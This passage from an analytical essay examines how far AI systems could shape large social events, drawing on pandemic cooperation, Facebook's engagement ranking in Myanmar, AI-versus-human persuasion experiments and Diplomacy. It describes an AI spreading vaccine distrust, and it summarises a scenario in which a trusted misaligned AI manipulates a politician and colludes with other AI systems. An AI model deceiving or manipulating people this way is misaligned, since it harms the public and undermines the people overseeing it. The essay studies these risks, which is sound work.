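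Countries with similar knowledge of the virus got very different results. Marziano and colleagues cite studies in which contact tracing found 31% of cases in Colombia, 53% in Singapore and 98% in South Korea. Trust may explain part of the difference, because contact tracing works only if people say whom they have met. But the countries also differed in staff, money and the size of their outbreaks. A country where people trust the government may also have better hospitals and more honest officials, so comparing trust with vaccination or infection rates across countries can mislead in the same way as the overall figures on peacekeepers.

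Public cooperation can determine whether an outbreak shrinks or grows. Suppose each case would lead to 2.5 others in an unvaccinated population, and a vaccine prevents 80% of infections. If 80% of people accept it, each case leads to an average of 0.9 others (2.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8)), and after ten rounds of infection, new cases per round fall to about a third of their original number. If only 70% accept the same vaccine, given the same scientific advice, the average is 1.1, and new cases per round grow to about 2.6 times their original number. This calculation leaves out immunity from past infection and the precautions people take when cases rise, both of which would narrow the gap.

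Some decisions would have remained difficult even with perfect forecasts and full cooperation. Shulman includes school closures among the policies that AI advice would have improved. An excellent forecaster might tell a government that closing schools for a term would prevent 500 deaths, mostly among old people, and set every child back two months in learning. The government would still have to decide whether this was worth it, and more data would not settle that question. Parents and grandparents might disagree even if they accepted every figure. Whether the losing side goes along with the decision depends partly on how legitimate the decision is.

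### Changing a pandemic by social means alone

Biological misuse is a more direct route to catastrophe. Without it, an AI that could only talk to people would have to wait for an outbreak and then try to influence how people responded.

An AI could do a great deal of harm when an epidemic is close to the line between growing and shrinking, because it can start growing if fewer people accept a vaccine or stay at home when ill. The AI would not need a detailed forecast to know that spreading distrust would probably make things worse. But it could not choose how many people would die or when the epidemic would peak, because chance, new variants and the public's own reactions would affect both. More deaths would also frighten some people into taking the precautions that the AI had talked them out of. To lower vaccine acceptance by ten percentage points in a country of 50 million, the AI would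 have to change the minds of five million people while doctors, relatives and other AI systems were telling them the opposite.

To help, an AI could start with far fewer people. A health minister who follows good advice can approve a working test within days. But at the time, human experts gave much of the advice on Shulman's list, so an AI's advantage would come less from reasoning that no human could match than from working quickly and cheaply and being believed.

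## Facebook in Myanmar: large social effects from a system that planned nothing

To turn a country against a vaccine, an AI would have to reach millions of people. Facebook's system for ranking posts already reached that many in Myanmar, where about 20 million people used the site by 2018. In the preceding years, Facebook carried a huge number of hateful posts about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and in 2017 the country's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya. Investigators agree that Facebook played some part in this, but the ranking system's contribution is much less clear.

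### How an engagement-ranked feed works

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. An engagement-ranked feed puts the posts that the user is most likely to react to at the top. Each time someone opens the app, the system does roughly the following:

1. It gathers posts from the user's friends, pages and groups, and often from accounts the user does not follow.
2. For each post, it estimates the chance that this user will click, comment or share, based on past behaviour.
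3. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds the results to get a single score.
4. It shows the posts in order of their scores.
5. It records what the user does, which improves the next estimates.

The score for a post is therefore

score = (w₁ × chance of a click) + (w₂ × chance of a comment) + (w₃ × chance of a share).

Suppose a click has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. A cousin's wedding photo has a 20% chance of a click, a 3% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share, so it scores 0.6. A rumour about a crime by someone of another religion has chances of 15%, 6% and 3%, so it scores 1.35. The rumour ranks above the photo even though fewer people would click on it.

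A post with enough comments would go to the top even if half of them called it a lie. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) quotes a leaked 2019 company document explaining that the system could show a post to more people because someone commented that they hated it. Comments are a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people care about. After riots in 2014, Facebook gave users in Myanmar stickers with messages such as "Think before you share" to put on hateful posts. Activists noticed that the system apparently counted the stickers as engagement, which made the hateful posts more visible.

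Small changes in ranking can greatly change how far a post spreads. Suppose a post gets 1,000 views at first, and every 100 views lead to 90 more through shares and comments. The post eventually gets 10,000 views (1,000 / (1 − 0.9)). If a slightly higher ranking raises the 90 to 95, the post gets 20,000.

### What happened in Myanmar

Facebook spread through Myanmar quickly. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the non-profit, reports that fewer than 1% of people had a smartphone or home internet in 2009. By January 2018, the country had as many Facebook users as internet users. Most phones came with the app already installed, and many people relied on it for news.

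In July 2014, a viral post falsely blamed two Muslim men for the rape of a Buddhist girl in Mandalay. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. At the time, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the whole country, based in Dublin. According to Amnesty International, activists and experts warned the company every year from 2012 to 2017 that it risked contributing to mass violence.

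Much of the hatred was organised. UN investigators concluded in 2024, based on an analysis of 43 Facebook pages, that the army had secretly run a network of pages to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya (The Star, *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*, 2024).

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began what the army called "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine State. They killed thousands of Rohingya, raped women and girls, and burned down hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention, AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts, according to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas*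 (2026). Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair.

Three earlier investigations had considered Facebook's role. The United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that social media's role was "significant". Its chairman had gone further that March, speaking of a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission named the army as the main perpetrator. It also called for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence, and regretted that the company could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in the country.

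BSR consulted about 60 people in Myanmar and on related visits, as well as Facebook employees. It found that people had used Facebook to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), Facebook manager Warofka accepted that the company had not done enough before 2018. Many news outlets treated this as a confession, but *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (Opinio Juris, 2018) argues that BSR's review gives a different picture.

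Amnesty International reached the strongest conclusion. Using documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, it found that the company, by then called Meta, had "substantially contributed" to the abuses and that its algorithms had actively promoted incitement.

### What is known about the ranking system's share

The army planned and carried out the killings. Hateful posts were widespread on Burmese-language Facebook, and the company was slow to remove them. The people spreading them used sensational headlines and asked for likes and shares, tactics that suit a feed ranked by engagement. But nobody has established how many fewer people would have believed the propaganda, or how many fewer would have died, if the feed had been chronological.

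The leaked documents provide some evidence about ranking in general. In 2019, an employee wrote that the company had experimented with ranking posts without predicting which ones users would share, and that this had reduced misinformation and hate by its own measures. In Myanmar, a 2020 company investigation found that over 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, an extremist monk, had come from automatic recommendations after other videos. The same feature accounted for about half of the time people in Myanmar spent watching Facebook videos, so the monk's video probably relied on it more than most.

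This is fairly good evidence that Facebook's systems promoted hateful material, but most of it dates from two or three years after the killings. The UN mission had no information about how the algorithms worked, and critics faulted BSR's review for leaving out the algorithms' effects. Amnesty International's conclusion about 2017 is therefore partly an inference from later documents and from what people remembered seeing.

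Payments to publishers may have mattered as much as ranking. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar belonged to legitimate news organisations. In 2016, Facebook began paying publishers in Myanmar according to how much engagement their articles received. Legitimate news organisations had two of the top ten sites in 2017 and none in 2018. The researcher Victoire Rio told Amnesty International that many of the clickbait sites that replaced them amplified stories against the Rohingya, but that some of their owners only wanted to make money. A few supported the civilian party that had long opposed military rule.

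Some of the violence linked to Facebook did not depend on ranking. In September 2017, chain messages warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and others warned Muslims that Buddhists were. Activists linked these messages to at least three violent incidents. Users forwarded the messages to one another on Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service, so a chronological feed would not have stopped them.

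The army did not need Facebook to give orders to its soldiers either. It had burned villages and driven out civilians in other campaigns since the 1960s, and the UN mission found a level of coordination possible only under a single command. The feed probably influenced civilian mobs and public support for the operations more than it influenced what the troops did.

American courts have not decided whether Facebook's algorithm caused harm. Rohingya refugees sued Meta, but a judge dismissed the case because they had filed it too late. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal in April 2026 for a different reason, that US law protects companies from liability for publishing what their users post. *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reports that by June the refugees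 had asked the full court to rehear the case.

### Evidence from outages and experiments

The best-known evidence that Facebook can increase violence comes from Germany. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees over about two years from 2015. In weeks when a far-right party's Facebook page had more posts about refugees, attacks increased more in towns where more people used Facebook. The pattern largely disappeared during internet and Facebook outages. Outages are presumably unrelated to how people feel about refugees, so this is better evidence of causation than a simple correlation. But an outage cuts off groups and private messages as well as the ranked feed, so the study is evidence about Facebook as a whole rather than the feed alone.

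Researchers can isolate the effect of ranking by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move politically hostile posts up or down in people's X feeds. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American X users to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one.

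| Experiment | Participants | Length | Change to the feed | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Over 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | Ranked to chronological | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 10 days | Hostile posts moved up or down | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of feeling toward the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues, users who began with the chronological feed | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Half switched to ranked | Views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
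| Gauthier and colleagues, users who began with the ranked feed | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Half switched to chronological | None detected |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. For example, 41% of those who switched to the ranked feed did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The party loyalties of those who switched did not change, nor did their hostility toward the other party.

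Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why switching the ranking on had an effect but switching it off did not. The ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, and people who later switch to a chronological feed still see posts from those accounts. Much of the effect may therefore remain. Participants in the Meta experiment had already been using ranked feeds, so it could have missed an effect for the same reason.

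However, only about a quarter of the participants were using the chronological feed at the start, and people who choose it may respond differently from those who don't. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar factors, but could not rule out differences in personality. Their results also depend on what X's algorithm promoted in the summer of 2023, and a feed that favoured the other side might have had the opposite effect.

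### Why these experiments can miss an effect on a society

An experiment that changes one person's feed leaves everyone else's unchanged. Suppose the ranked feed makes its users 1 point more hostile to a minority, and that living in a society where everyone else uses it adds another 6 points, through conversations, newspapers and politicians' speeches. People who get a chronological feed in the experiment are still 6 points more hostile because they live in that society. The experiment therefore measures a difference of 1 point, although ranking has increased hostility in the society by 7.

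A whole society may also change less than the individual results suggest, for example if the hatred in the feed leads teachers and religious leaders to speak out. An experiment on individuals cannot show whether the wider effect is larger or smaller. It also does not affect publishers' incentives, since nobody in Myanmar would have closed a clickbait site because a few thousand people had switched to a chronological feed.

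A feed's effect on violence is also hard to measure because very few people commit it. If a feed doubled the share of people ready to join a mob from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, their number among 20 million users would rise from 2,000 to 4,000, while the average opinion could stay almost the same. An experiment with 2,500 people in each of two groups would include, on average, fewer than one such person in total. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group, and would have to identify which of them were ready to join a mob.

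For these reasons, the Meta experiment does not show that ranking was harmless in Myanmar. The experiments on X do not show that ranking was an important cause either, since a small change in Americans' policy views is very different from a massacre. The German study is more relevant, but Germany had independent newspapers and working courts, and its army was not running a campaign of hatred.

### A contribution without a forecast

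If Amnesty International is right about Facebook's ranking system, a fairly simple AI contributed to a genocide without forecasting it. The system predicted clicks, comments and shares, and nothing in its score represented violence. It would have filled people's feeds with football if football had drawn more comments. The generals planned the killings, and any contribution from the feed was a side effect of ranking posts by predicted engagement.

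The case supports one part of the long-chain argument, that a system may help cause a very large social event just by choosing which messages people see. The argument also requires that such a system can choose the event, and the case does not show this. Facebook's system predicted only what each user would do next, so it was not following a long chain of consequences. Several activists did foresee the danger, because they understood the country's politics and could see what was spreading.

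The feed's lack of foresight is not very reassuring, because a more capable system that optimised a similar proxy metric might do more harm just by holding people's attention better. People with their own aims can also use such a system, as the army did, and they need to know only that frightening posts spread well.

### Whether a feed could learn to aim

Someone might reply that a system that can measure its social effects could learn to choose them. Facebook could already measure some of its effects. According to one leaked document, staff had "reasonable metrics" for whether a change to the ranking was likely to increase hate speech or misinformation. A company that can measure hate speech could set a target for it and raise or lower it, as it does with comments.

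A company that wanted its feed to reduce riots would need different data. It would need reliable records of where and when riots took place, and enough riots to learn from. It would also have to vary the ranking by district instead of by person, because a riot involves many people who influence one another.

Suppose a country has 300 districts, each with a 3% chance of a riot in any month, and a new feed ranking would lower this to 2%. The company tries it in half of the districts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, it would need about 3,800 district-months of data from each half. Testing this one change would therefore take just over two years, while a feed can collect millions of clicks and comments in a day. A real test would probably need even more data, since riots spread between neighbouring districts and an election or a coup could change the risk everywhere at once.

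The company could get faster results by measuring hate speech instead of riots. But hate speech would be another proxy metric, and reducing it might not reduce riots by much. A few local rumours of an imminent attack may be far more dangerous than a larger number of ordinary insults.

It therefore looks possible to learn how to raise or lower the rate of common kinds of violence. Müller and Schwarz detected a link from outside the company using about 3,000 attacks, and a platform with detailed logs could presumably learn more from the same events. Genocides and civil wars are far too rare to learn from in this way, and few countries have records of what each person saw on a screen beforehand.

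## Persuasion contests between AI systems and expert humans

Unlike Facebook's ranking system, which could only choose among posts that people had already written, a chatbot can write its own arguments and answer objections. Researchers can find out within minutes whether it has changed someone's mind, so developers can train and test persuasion on huge numbers of conversations, which they cannot do with riots or wars. If AI can become superhuman at any social skill by learning from data, persuasion is a likely candidate.

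### The contests

In an early contest won by AI, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, 2025) paired each quiz taker with a human or AI persuader, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the humans in both cases, but the humans were ordinary online workers competing for a £10 bonus.

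Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the humans a much better chance. Their four experiments, released in June 2026 and revised in November, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments worked as follows:

1. A participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100.
2. The platform randomly assigned the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat with an AI about something non-political.
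3. The two exchanged text messages, typically for six rounds and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.
4. The participant rated the proposal again.

The effect of a persuader is

average final rating after persuasion − average final rating after the control chat,

adjusted for the ratings people gave at the start. AI systems from four companies shifted opinion by about 13 points on average across the three experiments. Every group of humans did worse.

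| Human persuaders | Selection | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | Representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | From the top tenth or so of 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

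The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best of them could win £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI.

There is little sign that any individual beat the AI, although a few could have done so without raising their group's average by much. The researchers made 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments, and none was higher than the AI's. The best person shifted opinion by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

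Some conditions favoured the AI. The humans could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and a canvasser who is persuasive on a doorstep may be less persuasive when typing to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians.

### Coaching the humans and slowing down the AI

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They used a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. When the debaters are compared only with the AI in the same experiment,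 its lead was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after.

The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and message length. Normally, it sent about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message, it tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

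So with equal time and space, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. This is impressive for a system that learned mostly from text, but its lead apparently came from writing more and faster. That is still a real advantage, because AI systems won't be slowed down outside experiments.

However, people outside an experiment can also use AI. A canvasser allowed to paste in a chatbot's replies would presumably do about as well as the chatbot, while contributing very little. These contests show that humans without AI tools can no longer compete at persuasion in text, but they don't show that AI is decisively superhuman at it by the standard that allows humans ordinary AI tools.

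### What makes an AI persuasive

The best evidence on what makes an AI persuasive comes from an earlier study in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, varying the models and their instructions to see how much each change added to the shift in opinion.

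| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's basic training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with different later training by the company | 3.5 |
| Training to select persuasive replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same training, in leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

To make a chatbot more persuasive, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference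 to their persuasiveness.

Personalisation added little, even when the models knew a person's age, politics and reasons for their view. The models did better by giving everyone more facts than by finding each person's psychological weak spot, which is how many people fear AI will persuade. Telling the models to appeal to a person's moral values, or to listen and ask about their experiences, worked worse than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could.

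Across instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The later contests with human experts fit this pattern. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when the researchers limited it. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. But at 0.3 points each, 25 extra claims would make the full-speed AI 7.5 points more persuasive than the limited one, and the actual difference was only 4.2 points, so later claims probably add less than earlier ones.

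Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims in the *Science* study as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% with instructions to use facts and 78% with other instructions. The most persuasive settings combined would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, but 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

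The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive. In the contests with experts, participants mostly could not tell which persuaders had made false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. An AI may therefore lose little persuasiveness by sticking to the truth, but its audience will do little to punish it for making false claims.

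### Seven newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on two American political issues with 19,145 people. It measured the share of people who supported a position, so its figures are not directly comparable with shifts in average ratings.

The chatbots raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They shifted opinion against a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video in an earlier experiment. But the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. Campaign videos might also be more persuasive if voters gave them that much attention.

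In the second of the two experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model, at 18.7 points, and xAI's Grok 4 was the least, at 11.8. The instructions to use facts raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Across individual conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion, while urging people to take a specific action had the strongest association. These correlations may not be causal, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who already seems convinced.

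This makes the explanation based on facts less certain. The experiment that limited the AI's speed and length is good evidence that saying more helps, because the researchers assigned the limits at random. It is weaker evidence that factual claims are the reason, because longer messages also contain more examples and more answers to objections, and their length alone may make the case look stronger.

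### Whether social skill resists optimisation

Developers paid people to talk to a chatbot, recorded how their opinions changed, and used tens of thousands of these conversations to train a measurably better persuader. One sceptic quoted earlier argued that AI could not get good at influencing people because nobody can simulate human minds for it to practise on. For persuasion, this objection now looks wrong, because the chatbot could practise on real people.

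In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, values or listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI was 6.0 points ahead of them. This counts against another defence, that the AI won only because the humans copied its factual style instead of using their own strengths, such as empathy.

The claim that no social skill can be learned from data is therefore false. But these experiments tested a narrow skill. The AI had to change a stranger's opinion on one issue, with the goal fixed in advance and the result available immediately. It did not have to keep a promise or find terms that two hostile groups would both accept. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, creating new ideologies and shaping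 what everyone thinks everyone else believes. Training data on these abilities is much harder to collect, and Linch considers AI's persuasive abilities less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

Some people might hope that mathematics limits persuasion. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) considers a persuader who has a list of true facts and wants to choose which to mention to raise a listener's belief in some claim above a certain level. This is difficult because each fact can change the meaning of the others. A suspect who bought a rope may look guilty. If the listener learns that he is a climber, the rope looks innocent, but if they then learn that he gave up climbing years ago, it looks suspicious again. With 40 facts, there are about a trillion possible selections (2⁴⁰).

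Wojtowicz proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed selection is quick to check, but most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly find a successful one in every case. The result concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that picking examples to support a particular conclusion is sometimes easy. A persuader also needs only a selection that works better than a rival's, not the best possible one. Humans face the same difficulty, so the proof doesn't show how far ahead of them an AI could get. It also assumes that the persuader knows how the listener would react to every combination of facts, which no real persuader does. In the experiments, the AI did well without solving anything like this problem.

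### Donations, petitions and fading effects

People who change their answers on a survey may not act differently afterwards, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

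Participants were deciding what to do with real money, and the AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But the sums were tiny, and people may be more generous with a bonus they have just received than with their own savings. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on donations.

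Success at changing opinions also does not predict success at changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, tested AI persuasion on 14,779 people, using outcomes that included signing real petitions and giving to charity. The AI had sizeable effects on behaviour, but these did not correlate with its effects on attitudes. Giving people more information changed their attitudes, but there was no evidence that it changed their behaviour. A developer who trained an AI on opinion ratings as a proxy for changing behaviour could therefore end up with one that is poor at recruiting or fundraising.

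Changes in opinion also fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the later contests again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Any measurable effect so long after a 14-minute chat is remarkable, but the AI's lead by then was only 1.5 points.

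### From one conversation to an electorate

The effect on a whole electorate depends on three quantities:

change in the total = shift per person × share of voters reached × share of the shift that lasts.

Suppose an AI shifts the people it talks to by 10 percentage points, reaches 2% of voters, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The total then moves by

10 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.08 points.

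In a country with 30 million voters, the AI would talk to 600,000 people. It would change how 60,000 of them planned to vote, and 24,000 of those changes would last until election day. This could decide an extremely close election but would make no difference in most. If only 14% of the effect lasted, as it did several months after the contests, the change would be less than 0.03 percentage points. The calculation also assumes, generously, that a shift in opinion becomes an equal shift in votes.

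A campaign could get more out of the same conversations by choosing where to hold them. If all 600,000 people lived in a region with a tenth of the country's voters, the AI would reach 20% of the voters there and move that region's result by 0.8 points. This would still only change the odds of winning, and it would help most where the result was already in doubt.

Reaching even 2% of voters could be difficult. The experiments paid people to take part, but a campaign has to find people who want to discuss politics with a machine. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu that summarises a *Science* news feature, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so. At that rate, a campaign would have to approach about 66 million people, more than twice the number of voters in the example, to get 600,000 conversations.

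The cost of finding an audience also reduces AI's price advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. Persuading the 60,000 voters in the example would therefore cost between $2.9 million and $4.4 million instead of $6 million. Newer models are probably more persuasive than the one behind this estimate, but that does not make it easier to find strangers who are willing to talk to them.

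Each participant in the contests heard from only one side, but rival campaigns can use the same technology. An opposing campaign that reached half as many voters with an equally good AI would cancel half of the effect, and one that reached just as many might cancel all of it. The companies that supply the models might then have more influence than either campaign, because they could decide which positions their models argue for.

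Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman tool for persuasion, its effects should be visible, and finds no evidence of them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations are using AI to hold conversations with the public. Both can be true, because AI persuasion may be having small effects that are hard to detect. Nobody could pick out a change of 0.08 points from election results, for example. The lack of visible results is much better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

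### Mercier's case against superhuman persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people worry too much about AI persuasion. *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025) reproduces his argument from an earlier podcast interview.

Mercier's main point is that attention is scarce. The internet already has more articles on any political topic than anyone will read, so another thousand will change very little. The media also mostly supply what people want. He puts fake news at no more than 2% or 3% of the information on social networks, and says its readers are overwhelmingly people with extreme views who already agree with it. His argument fits rich democracies better than Myanmar, where many people relied on Facebook for news.

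He accepts that large changes of opinion occur, such as many individuals becoming more favourable to gay marriage over several decades. But in his view this happens only when an issue is in the news for a long time and people hear arguments from family, friends and colleagues. An AI cannot easily create those conditions, and cannot create them for every issue at once.

Mercier also expects a personalised argument to be more persuasive than a general one, but less likely to spread. Much persuasion happens in two steps, where some people hear an argument from the media and then repeat it to others. Suppose every ten people who change their minds persuade five more, who pass the argument on at the same rate. The total effect is then twice the direct effect (1 / (1 − 0.5)). If an argument is tailored so closely to its first listener that every ten people persuade only one more, the total effect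 is 11% larger than the direct effect (1 / (1 − 0.1)).

He made this case before the contests with human experts, and said he knew little about language models. Some of what has happened since supports him. Effects fade, audiences are hard to find, and AI persuasion has not visibly transformed politics. He seems to have been wrong about the source of AI's advantage, since personalisation has added little and quantity has added a lot. The most effective arguments in these experiments were general, and people could in principle repeat them to their friends.

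His argument about attention is strong against an AI that has to interrupt people, but weaker against one they already consult. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and an assistant with many regular users does not need to advertise for an audience.

### Trusted advisers and many channels

The LessWrong essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* develops this reply. It argues that a future AI may be like an adviser whose advice has been excellent for months, so that trusting it is usually sensible, and that people go wrong by imagining a salesman instead.

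In the essay's main example, such an AI tries to convince a politician that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. It mentions the concern in its usual helpful tone. A chief of staff, a think-tank report and many constituent emails all seem to confirm the claim, but AI has shaped each of them. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments. The politician has no particular reason to check this claim more carefully than the AI's many true ones.

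Long-term use could also increase an AI's effect on an electorate, even if the AI became no more persuasive in any single conversation. Suppose 30% of voters use an assistant that raises an issue with them once a month. Each conversation shifts them by 10 points, and 40% of any shift survives to the next month. The effects build up until the users are about 6.7 points from where they started just before each new conversation (10 × (0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + ...)). The total moves by 2 points, or 25 times as much as in the earlier example. Most of the increase comes from reaching 15 times as many people, and the rest from the build-up over several months.

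No experiment has tested whether effects build up like this, and they may not. People who have heard an argument five times may stop responding to it, and nobody's rating can go past the end of the scale. An assistant that pushed the same view on millions of users would be fairly easy to catch, because journalists and researchers could ask it the same questions and publish the answers.

Private advice to one politician is harder to check from outside. Rival AI systems could expose a lie, but the essay argues that they probably wouldn't always be able to see it or willing to report it. It also argues that leaders who distrust their AI would be slower than competitors who don't. The essay deliberately assumes bad conditions, including misaligned systems that may cooperate with one another, and its scenario depends on their controlling much of what a politician sees. In a government that uses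 several independent systems and whose staff still meet people face to face, the politician could ask the accused adviser's colleagues.

The contests provide little evidence either way about this kind of influence. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. The politician's AI manipulates, and it draws on trust that a stranger in a 14-minute chat lacks. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their AI's lead may not hold against human persuaders whom the audience already knows, so the accused adviser may also have an advantage.

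Even a very persuasive adviser would be unreliable for a plan that depends on winning over several particular people. In the contests, the AI won over 48% of those who had opposed a proposal. If it had the same chance with each of three officials, independently, it would win over all three only about 11% of the time (0.48³). Changing an official's stated opinion is also easier than getting that official to order an arrest or call off a ceasefire.

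## Diplomacy: why calculation alone does not teach a system to cooperate with people

The persuasion contests tested whether one speaker could change one listener's mind. A negotiator also has to predict what the other side will do after the talks and make promises it will believe. AI researchers have studied these skills since the 1980s with the board game Diplomacy. In the early 2020s, Meta built a program that calculated extremely well but played poorly alongside people. Meta's later programs succeeded only after learning from records of human games.

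### How the game works

In Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power, and a player who controls 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs. They can promise one another anything, and no rule makes them keep their promises. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. The game uses no dice. *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (Every, 2025) explains that each unit has a strength of 1 and that a neighbouring unit can add 1 by supporting it. Players usually need support from one another's units to advance, even though only one player can win outright.

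### Why self-play works in chess

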